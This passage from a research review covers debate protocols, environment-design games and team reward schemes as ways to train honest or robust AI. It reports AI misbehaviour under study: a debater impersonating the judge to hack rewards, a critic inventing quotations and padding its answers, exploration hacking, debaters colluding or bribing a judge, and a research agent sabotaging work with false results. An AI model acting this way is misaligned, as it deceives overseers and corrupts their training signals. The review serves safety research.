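2. Alice says whether *p* is too low (*a* = 1), about right (*a* = 0) or too high (*a* = −1), and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and an agreed rule converts it into a verdict *m* on the original claim, either 1 or 0. Alice gets *r* × *a* × (*m* − *p*).
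4. Alice picks one subclaim, to which Bob's estimates give a probability *s*, and says whether *s* is too low, about right or too high (*b* = 1, 0 or −1). The judge rules the subclaim true or false, written *o* = 1 or 0, and Alice gets *b* × (*o* − *s*).

Alice's payoff is the total of these payments,

*r*² × [draw matches her answer] + *ra*(*m* − *p*) + *b*(*o* − *s*),

and Bob's is its negative. With *d* levels of splitting, the first payment is multiplied by *r* to the power *d* + 1, and the power falls by one each round until the judge's ruling counts in full.

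#### A claim with two subclaims

Suppose the claim is that a bridge is safe, which requires both sound steel and sound foundations. The table gives Alice's average payments when *r* = 1/2.

| Case | First payment | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is safe, both honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bridge is safe, Bob says 0.6, then 0.8 for each part | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
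| Bridge is safe, Bob says 0.6, then 1 for each part | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Bridge is unsafe, Alice lies, Bob says 0, then 0.5 for each part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Bob gives a 20% chance that only the steel is faulty, 20% that only the foundations are, and 60% that both are sound. He passes the consistency check because the 60% matches his first estimate of 0.6. But Alice says that the implied 0.8 chance that the steel is sound is too low, the judge finds the steel sound, and she gains 0.2. In the third row, Bob returns to the truth a step earlier and is penalised for the inconsistency instead. Either way, he loses 0.1 more than he would have by being honest.

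The last row is an obfuscated argument. A load test has shown that something is wrong with the bridge, but neither debater knows which part is faulty. Bob says that exactly one part is faulty and that each part is equally likely to be the faulty one. Alice gains nothing on average by challenging either estimate. If she had admitted that the bridge was unsafe, she would have got 0.25.

#### Why Alice leads

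Bob's estimates of 0.5 work only if Alice can't make better ones. If she secretly knew that the steel was faulty, she could say that 0.5 was too high and gain 0.5, even after lying about the bridge. That is twice what an honest Alice is guaranteed, so no one could tell from her score whether she had told the truth.

Bob's best estimates therefore depend on Alice's strategy. If she always hides the fault in the steel, he should give the steel a probability of 0 and the foundations a probability of 1. Those estimates would be badly wrong if she started hiding it in the foundations. Honesty works well for Alice whatever Bob does, but no single set of estimates is right for Bob against all of her strategies. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. They recommend updating Bob several times for each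 update to Alice during training.

The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and adjusts them whenever a test about as powerful as Alice can tell them from the truth. This process must end after a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice. Nobody could run the process in practice because every adjustment requires the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

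#### The theorem, its assumption and its cost

The main assumption is **stability**. A way of splitting a claim is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the verdict has at most a probability *ρe* of being wrong. For the bridge, *ρ* is 2, because two 20% risks can add up to 40%. If a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of the studies support it, *ρ* is 4. If it depends on 100 steps all being right, *ρ* is 100.

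The protocol sets *r* = 1/*ρ*. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her way of splitting is stable, she can average at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, however powerful. And for any Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(probability that she answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. If the assumptions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of them correctly in every approximate equilibrium that she leads. The tolerance *ε* can be made smaller by making the assumptions and the equilibrium more exact.

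With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a Bob who challenged them at random might need 100,000 debates to catch one hidden flaw. If *ρ* is 4, prover-estimator debate produces a useful training signal after about 4⁵, or 1,000, debates. But the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, because he has to consider every combination of answers. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The bound also includes a factor of 1/*η*², and *η* has to be smaller than the reward for honesty, which is itself tiny.

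If the only available arguments are unstable, Bob can defeat Alice even when she is right. The protocol then fails to accept a true answer, but it does not reward a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the original theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for Alice to lead. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to challenge. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support a claim, one bad study could reverse the majority, so Bob can object and win. If she says that two thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies she cites don't support it. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie by challenging one at random, and about a 94% chance of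 catching at least one over ten debates.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than about *ρ*^*d* queries if it treats human judgement as a black box, so a protocol that used far fewer would have to rely on some assumption about how people judge.

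### From equilibrium to an honest model

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and they need four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game.
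- In every such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes at no more than a known rate.
- The rate stays low after deployment.
- The company can tolerate that many mistakes.

The theorem supports only part of the second claim. The first claim could fail through **exploration hacking**, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, but they say nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.

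For the second claim, they compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and asks a judge about each one. Debate is meant to give nearly the same answers by following a single path. But the full procedure could also be wrong. Alice might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss it. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their shared biases would not. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that debaters might bribe or threaten a judge, which requires only that the judge believe they could follow through.

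The third claim relies on continuing debate training during deployment. The fourth relies on having the agent work in an offline data centre that staff reset after each period of work, perhaps 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake is as harmful as possible and argue that a small number of them would still not be catastrophic. The argument doesn't apply to settings where one mistake could be catastrophic.

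### Experiments with trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on questions about short stories, which the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. This setup favoured debate, since the debaters always had something useful to reveal.

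In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the judge the whole problem. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both Alice, who solved competition-style maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge, a weaker model that they did not train, voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the remaining share.

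| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, scored by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, scored by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, scored on the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's scores and the true answers. The difference of two percentage points is small, and the statistical method overstates its certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The larger benefit came later in training. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text impersonating the judge or an opponent. With Bob present, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

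Bob did not become honest, though. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from the reward to attack them anyway. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

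It is less clear whether Bob needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those the judge scored highest. On 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing stronger critiques brought no measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that untrained critics gave no advantage over training Alice alone. The results may differ because selecting among a few dozen answers tests a critic much less than long training does, since long training lets Alice learn to get round a Bob who never changes.

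*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate between untrained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate on reading questions. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Neither larger model learned reliably. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and in a sample debate Bob's estimates stayed near 0.5.

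Guan and Hou conclude that payoffs with a good equilibrium do not guarantee that training will find it. But their experiment is a weak test of this protocol, because they scored Bob on the accuracy of his estimates instead of giving him the negative of Alice's payoff, and the smallest model's Alice barely changed during training. They also did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Could the debaters collude?

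Opposed payoffs are meant to prevent collusion. If Bob stays silent about a flaw that he could expose, his payoff falls from 1 to −1, and Alice gains what he loses. No joint plan can raise both their scores. The 2019 paper on truth-telling warns that this protection disappears if the payoffs are not zero-sum. Suppose a designer also adds 3 to each debater's payoff whenever the judge feels confident, and the judge feels confident only when nobody objects. Bob's silence then gives him 2 instead of 1, and gives Alice 4 instead of −1.

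Even with opposed payoffs, equally skilled debaters could take turns letting each other's lies pass. Each would average 0, the same as in honest debate. Either could gain 2 in a debate by exposing a lie it was meant to let pass, and training that rewards each debate separately should reinforce doing so.

That reply assumes the debaters sometimes try breaking the agreement. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple debate assumes the debaters are really opposed, while advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. They could do this if they cared about something other than their scores. Such collusion is a form of exploration hacking, and the evidence that Buhl and colleagues want would help rule it out. One of their proposed tests is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward then falls sharply, Bob had been missing or withholding arguments that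 would have beaten her. But Bob could pass the test if he never tried those arguments, and Buhl and colleagues expect to need new methods that examine the inside of the model.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same network played both roles, but the roles became more opposed during training. Bob often conceded early on and rarely did so by the end. This suggests that sharing a network does not by itself lead to collusion, but the experiment did not use models with a hidden reason to cooperate.

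The judge could also collude if it is an AI system standing in for a person. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a judge that tests show to be incapable of such scheming, but they doubt this will work once judges have to be highly capable.

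## A designer of training environments and the agent trained in them

In the coding experiment with a solver and an auditor, the designer chose the penalties, but the programming tasks came from a fixed collection. In **unsupervised environment design**, the designer chooses the tasks by building training environments, called levels, in which an agent learns by acting. For example, a developer might supply a simulated maze and leave the designer to place the walls. The agent's payoff is its return, the total reward it collects in a level. The designer has a separate payoff, which determines what the agent practises on.

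Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced the approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) because developers can rarely list every situation an agent will meet. A simpler method, **domain randomisation**, chooses the open settings at random, but randomly placed blocks seldom form anything like a maze, and the levels don't get harder as the agent improves.

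### Paying for failure, success or regret

Suppose the designer can build three levels. Its score is either the negative of the agent's return (so it is rewarded when the agent fails), the return itself (so it is rewarded when the agent succeeds), or the agent's regret.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Designer's score for failure | Designer's score for success | Designer's score for regret |
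|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A designer rewarded for the agent's failure builds the impossible level, for instance by walling off the goal. The agent then gets 0 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. A designer rewarded for the agent's success builds the easy level, which the agent has almost mastered. A designer rewarded for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, builds the hard level, where that gap is largest. The impossible level has no regret because no agent could do better there. Once the agent's return on the hard level rises above 0.9, the easy level has more regret and the designer switches to it.

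An agent trained against these designers in effect follows a rule for making decisions under ignorance. If the designer is rewarded when the agent fails, the agent maximises its worst-case return, a rule proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald. If the designer is rewarded for the agent's regret, the agent minimises its largest regret, which is Leonard Savage's **minimax regret** rule.

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures. Suppose successes are worth 8 to 10 and failures 0 to 2. Such a policy has a regret of at most 2, while a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 6, so minimax regret rules out the second policy. Wald's rule may not rule it out, because an impossible level can give every policy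 the same worst return.

### PAIRED

A designer usually doesn't know the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second agent to estimate it. The **protagonist** is the agent that the developer wants to train. The **antagonist** attempts the same levels and is on the designer's side. If their returns in a level are *U*_P and *U*_A, the three payoffs are:

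- designer: *U*_A − *U*_P
- antagonist: *U*_A − *U*_P
- protagonist: *U*_P − *U*_A.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the same game with each agent maximising its own return. This leaves their incentives unchanged, because neither agent can affect the other's return.

If the designer walls off the goal, both agents get 0 and so does the designer. To score, it must build a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions earn more, it also has a reason to make that level as easy as possible. Suppose the antagonist gets 0.9 for solving one level in 10 steps and 0.6 for solving another in 40. If the protagonist fails at both, the designer gets 0.9 from the shorter level and 0.6 from the longer one. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the shorter level, the designer has to build a harder one.

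#### Why the equilibrium minimises the worst regret

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three parties are in a Nash equilibrium and the designer and antagonist are jointly playing a best response. The designer and antagonist can then be treated as one team whose payoff is the negative of the protagonist's.

Let *v* be the regret at this equilibrium. Since the team is playing a best response, *v* is the largest regret it could cause the protagonist in any level. If another policy had a largest regret below *v*, the protagonist could switch to it and lower its regret against the team's current strategy. But in an equilibrium the protagonist cannot gain by switching, so no such policy exists.

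The proof requires the designer and antagonist to act jointly. Suppose the designer builds only a straight corridor, which both agents can solve, and neither agent can solve a maze. The designer gains nothing by building a maze, because both agents would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes, because it never meets one. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist's worst-case regret is as large as it can be. The designer and antagonist would gain if they changed together. If they don't act jointly, Dennis and colleagues can guarantee only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

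#### Results

Dennis and colleagues trained agents on small mazes in which the designer placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles. They then tested the agents, without further training, on mazes that people had designed.

| Designer during training | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Paid for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED did best, but its agents still failed most of these tests. In another experiment, the designer applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers stopped limiting those forces, a designer rewarded for making the robot fail drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's designer kept the task solvable even when its forces were not limited.

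### Problems with training and with regret

Dennis and colleagues' theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED probably won't reach one. Its designer and agents are neural networks, and the training objective has a complicated shape as a function of each party's parameters, so standard convergence results don't apply.

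Their solution is to give the designer a simpler job. Instead of building levels with a network, it assigns a probability *y* to each level in a fixed list. It maximises

(average score of the levels it picks) + *α* × (entropy of *y*),

where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For any policy the agent follows, the designer now has exactly one best response, in which each level's probability is proportional to e^(score/*α*). With *α* = 0.5 and regret as the score, the designer in the three-level example would pick the hard level about 69% of the time, the easy one 17% and the impossible one 14%.

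Monette and colleagues prove that training finds an approximate equilibrium if the designer learns much faster than the agent. The guarantee is only local, meaning that small changes to the agent's network would bring little improvement, but a very different policy might do better. Reaching the equilibrium can also take a lot of training, because halving the tolerance multiplies one term in the bound on training steps by 16. In practice, they relax some of the theorem's assumptions, for example by adding new levels to the list during training.

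#### Estimating regret

Measuring regret exactly requires an optimal policy for every level, and a developer who already had those policies would have little need to train an agent. PAIRED estimates regret by taking the antagonist's best return over several attempts and subtracting the protagonist's average return. This reduces noise, but luck can make the antagonist look more skilled than it is. If success in a level depends on a coin flip, the antagonist's best result in four attempts averages 0.94 and the protagonist's average is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 even though neither agent could do better.

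Another possible score is **learnability**, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. If the returns in the three-level example are success rates, learnability is 0 for the impossible level, 0.16 for the hard one and 0.09 for the easy one, so the designer still builds the hard level. A solvable level that the agent never solves has a regret of 1, the highest possible, but a learnability of 0, because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

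When the designer is rewarded for learnability, its payoff is no longer the opposite of the agent's, so Monette and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't apply. Their experiments give some support to both regret and learnability as scores. In mazes where they could calculate regret exactly, using it as the score led to by far the best performance on the worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of tasks, their method clearly beat earlier ones only when they used learnability.

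#### When regret cannot fall

Some regret may be unavoidable. Suppose cheese is behind one of two identical doors and a mouse can open only one. The best possible return is 1 whichever door hides the cheese, but a mouse that can't see it averages 0.5 at best, so its average regret never falls below 0.5. A designer rewarded for regret will keep building this level even after the mouse has nothing left to learn from it.

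The mouse has no reason to improve in an ordinary maze where its regret is 0.4. A policy that gets 0.6 in that maze and one that gets 1 both have a worst regret of 0.5, so both are minimax-regret policies. In 2024, Michael Beukman and colleagues proposed a refinement in which the agent first minimises its worst regret, then minimises regret on the remaining levels without making the worst case worse.

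### Preventing goal misgeneralisation

The first section described an agent that learned to reach red objects because the goal was the only red object in training. This failure is an example of **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended goal, called a *proxy goal*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a designer whose payoff is the agent's regret can prevent goal misgeneralisation.

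In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze during training. Going to the corner is the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than *C* below the best possible. A fraction *α* of training levels and a larger fraction *β* of deployment levels are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Monette and colleagues' formula.)

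#### Average return and worst-case regret

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Since training is never perfect, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it finds a policy whose average return is within *ε* of the best. They prove that if *α* is no larger than *ε*, this policy may pursue the proxy goal and fall more than *βC* short of the best average return in deployment.

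For example, let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let *α* and *ε* both be 1%. A mouse that always goes to the corner is optimal on 99% of training levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If *β* is 90% and *C* is 0.8, the same mouse can lose more than 0.72 in deployment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the minimum, that policy is within *ε* of optimal in deployment. In the basic model the agent can see the whole level, so one policy can be optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is 0. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most *ε* on any mix of levels the designer could choose, including the mix in deployment. A designer facing the corner-seeking mouse would keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. With *ε* at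 1%, the mouse loses at most 0.01 instead of more than 0.72.

The two results use the same *ε*, but the second sets a much stricter condition. An agent can fail completely on rare levels and still have a small average loss, but its worst-case regret is small only if it behaves near-optimally on every level. The first result shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is.

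If the designer falls short of the largest possible regret by up to *η*, the bound on the agent's loss becomes *ε* + *η*. When the agent can't see the whole level, unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee further. If the worst mix of levels has unavoidable regret of 0.5, as with the two doors, and the deployment levels have none, the bound rises to *ε* + 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that Beukman's refinement could address this.

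Conversely, they prove that in the fully observed case, any policy within *ε* of optimal for every possible mix of levels must have a worst-case regret within *ε* of the minimum. A developer who wants protection against every change in the mix therefore needs a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret, whatever method produces it.

#### The gridworld experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels available for training and then measured performance on distinguishing levels.

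| Environment | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the last environment, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, and opening each one uses up a key. The proxy goal also includes collecting keys for their own sake, so a mouse that misgeneralises wastes time collecting more keys than it can use.

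With domain randomisation, the mouse misgeneralised when the share of distinguishing levels was below those in the last column. It still performed well on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so it had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

The researchers compared this with two designers rewarded for regret. The first, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, samples random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. The second, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it has kept, such as moving a wall. Each used one of two regret estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. The other uses the exact best possible return, which can be calculated in these small mazes but not in general.

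In the corner environment, every regret-based method avoided misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. As the theory predicts, the regret-based designers usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have.

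The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, because they had to try out extra levels. Longer training with random levels helped only a little. In the dish environment, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion training steps with random levels still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested designers rewarded when the agent failed. In the corner environment, about 80% of the levels these designers kept under most training mixes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The resulting agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

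#### Where the methods fell short

As distinguishing levels became rarer, every regret-based method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually failed. A designer that can only select from random levels can't use a distinguishing level that never appears among them. When there were no distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The theorem assumes that the designer can already create such levels.

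In the keys environment, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate relies on the agent having done well at least once. If a mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, the designer takes one as the best possible result, estimates no regret, and so overlooks the levels the agent most needs to practise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's ability to edit levels made this worse by letting it follow the mistaken estimates further.

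The researchers also made the dish environment harder by recording the dish's position six times in the mouse's observations and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they recorded both once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. The shares in the table are therefore specific to these environments.

Finally, the method requires a correct reward on the rare levels. If the reward function gave points for reaching the corner, a mouse that went there would have no regret, and the designer would have no reason to move the cheese.

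### Language models that write their own environments

A maze designer can change only the settings a developer leaves open. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write whole environments as Python programs. Each program describes a situation, updates it after every action and calculates the reward. The same model then plays the agent that has to solve these environments.

Instead of an antagonist, SPADE uses hints. The designer writes one for each environment, and the agent attempts the environment both with and without it. The designer's basic score is

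(average return with the hint) − (average return without it).

In one environment about optical fibres, the agent averaged 0 without the hint and 1 with it, so the score was 1. In another, about audio, its average rose from 0.30 to 0.65, for a score of 0.35. An environment scores 0 if the agent always solves it or can't solve it even with the hint.

This works only if the agent could learn to succeed without the hint. Suppose the designer writes a game in which the agent must guess a random four-digit number, and the hint reveals the number. The score is then almost 1, but the agent has no skill to learn. Liu and colleagues instruct the designer not to reveal exact answers, though their fibre hint reveals most of the method.

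#### The theorem and the score used in training

Liu and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the agent performs optimally without hints in every valid environment whenever the game is in a Nash equilibrium in definite strategies. The assumptions are that a hinted agent always does as well as the best unhinted policy, and that some policy can match this performance everywhere without hints. The guessing game breaks both. They also treat the hints as fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover a designer that chooses hints to raise its score.

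In equilibrium, hints can't help in any environment the designer uses, because the agent could otherwise gain by switching to the policy that does equally well without them. The designer's score must therefore be 0. If hints helped in any other environment, the designer could gain by using that one instead. So hints don't help in any environment, which means the agent is already optimal in all of them.

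The actual training differed from this game in two ways. First, the designer's reward gave only 40% of the weight to regret, with negative values counted as 0. The other 60% went to a difficulty score, which was highest when the agent won between 40% and 60% of the time. An environment that the agent never wins without a hint can therefore have very high regret but lose most of the difficulty score. Second, one network played both roles, so an update to the designer also changed the agent, but the theorem's equilibrium assumes that each party can change its strategy alone.

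#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters to write and play reasoning games. The models' average scores across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning rose by 5.2, 5.7 and 8.1 points respectively. The table compares versions of the largest model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer scored for "learning potential" | 55.9 |
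| Without source documents | 53.5 |
| Without memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Fixed collection of hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Designer neither trained nor given memory | 40.5 |

The designer normally bases each environment on a document sampled from a large collection. Without these documents, it once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, so a good score alone does not keep the environments varied. In a separate experiment with simulated software tools, SPADE raised the largest model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9.

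The "learning potential" score is high when the agent's result in an environment is far above or below its recent average for that skill. If the average is 0.5, an environment the agent always solves gets the same score as one it never solves. The regret version did better, but it also included the difficulty score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regret.

For the smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, average regret was below zero for long stretches, meaning that the hints made the agent worse. The regret part of the reward can't have given the designer much guidance during those periods, yet both models improved by more than 5 points, so the difficulty score, the documents and the memory may account for much of the benefit. The experiments also measured ability, so they don't show whether hint-based regret prevents goal misgeneralisation in language models.

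#### A zero-sum version

COvolve, another system that brings environment design to language models, treats the interaction as a zero-sum game between the designer and the agent. If the agent's payoff is its return, the designer gains when the agent fails, so it has a reason to build impossible environments. Checking that every environment is solvable prevents this. If the best possible return is also the same in every environment, say 1, the designer's payoff differs from regret only by a constant, so the designer would build the same environments under either score.

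As in matching pennies, the equilibrium may be mixed. Suppose the agent has two programs. One gets 1 in environment A and 0.2 in B, and the other gets 0.2 in A and 1 in B. If the agent uses only one program, the designer can limit it to 0.2 by choosing the environment where that program does worse. If the agent picks between them at random with equal probability, it averages 0.6 whatever the designer does. The agent therefore has a reason to keep an older program even after learning one that does better in the designer's latest environment.

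## Shared and individual rewards for managers and workers

In unsupervised environment design, a single agent did the task. In many current systems, a manager model splits a task among several worker models and combines their outputs. A designer who trains such a team sees one result from many decisions and has to work out which decisions to reinforce, which is called the **credit assignment** problem.

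Designers can reward workers in three main ways. A shared reward gives every worker the team's score. An own-output reward scores each worker on its own piece of the work. A difference reward gives each worker the team's score minus what the team would have scored without that worker.

Suppose three workers, A, B and C, each write one module of a program, and the finished program is worth 12. Without A's module it would be worth 4, and without B's it would be worth 7. Without C's it would still be worth 12, because C's module repeats something B's already does. Each worker's own-output reward is the number of tests their module passes.

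| Worker | Shared reward | Own-output reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 0 |

C's module passes the most tests but adds nothing to the program, and only the difference reward reflects this. The designer can't calculate that reward from a single run. Someone has to repeat the task leaving out each worker in turn, or estimate what would have happened without them.

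A difference reward gives a worker the same incentives as a shared reward, because the amount it subtracts from the shared reward depends only on what the others do. It helps in training because the subtraction cancels much of the luck from other workers' performance, leaving a clearer signal about each worker's own decisions.

### A check that anyone can make

Suppose every worker gets 10 if at least one of them checks the finished product for safety, and 0 if nobody does. Checking reduces a worker's own payoff by 3. A lone worker would check, since that gives it 7 instead of 0. In a team, each worker would rather someone else checked. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

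In the symmetric equilibrium, all *n* workers randomise in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that a given worker doesn't check. A worker that checks gets 7. A worker that doesn't check gets 10 unless the other *n* − 1 workers all fail to check too, so it expects 10(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). The two are equal when

*q*^(*n*−1) = 0.3.

The probability that nobody checks is *q*^*n*, which is therefore

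0.3^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| Number of workers | Chance that a given worker checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 8 | 16% | 25% |
| Very many | Near 0% | Near 30% |

Adding workers makes the team less safe, even though any one of them could make the check. Raising the shared payoff from 10 to 30 reduces the risk by lowering the 0.3 in the formula to 0.1, but a team of five still fails to check 5.6% of the time. Difference rewards don't change the figures in the table, for the reason given above. Own-output rewards increase the risk, because a worker that earns nothing from the safety of the whole product never checks it.

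Now suppose the designer pays one named worker the 10 only if it makes the check itself. That worker gets 7 for checking and 0 for not checking, whatever the others do, so checking is its dominant strategy. The others can rely on it and collect their 10 without checking. The chance that nobody checks falls to zero, and any payment above 3 would have the same effect. This requires the designer to be able to tell a real check from a false report of one.

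Naming a worker may help even without changing its reward. Under the original shared reward, one worker checking while the rest do not is already an equilibrium, because the checker would get 0 instead of 7 if it stopped, and each of the others would get 7 instead of 10 if it also checked. There is one such equilibrium for each worker, and naming a worker helps the team settle on one. But this works only if the named worker expects nobody else to check, a condition that the private payment removes.

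The percentages in the table assume that the workers randomise independently, which copies of one model may not do. If five workers each check 26% of the time but always make the same choice, nobody checks 74% of the time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a related effect in groups of nine agents that divided their requests between two services. With two of the models, showing a group's members different numbers instead of the same one was enough to improve the group's results markedly, even though groups chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases.

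### Teams with and without a safety lead

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other.

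In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would exceed the budget. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

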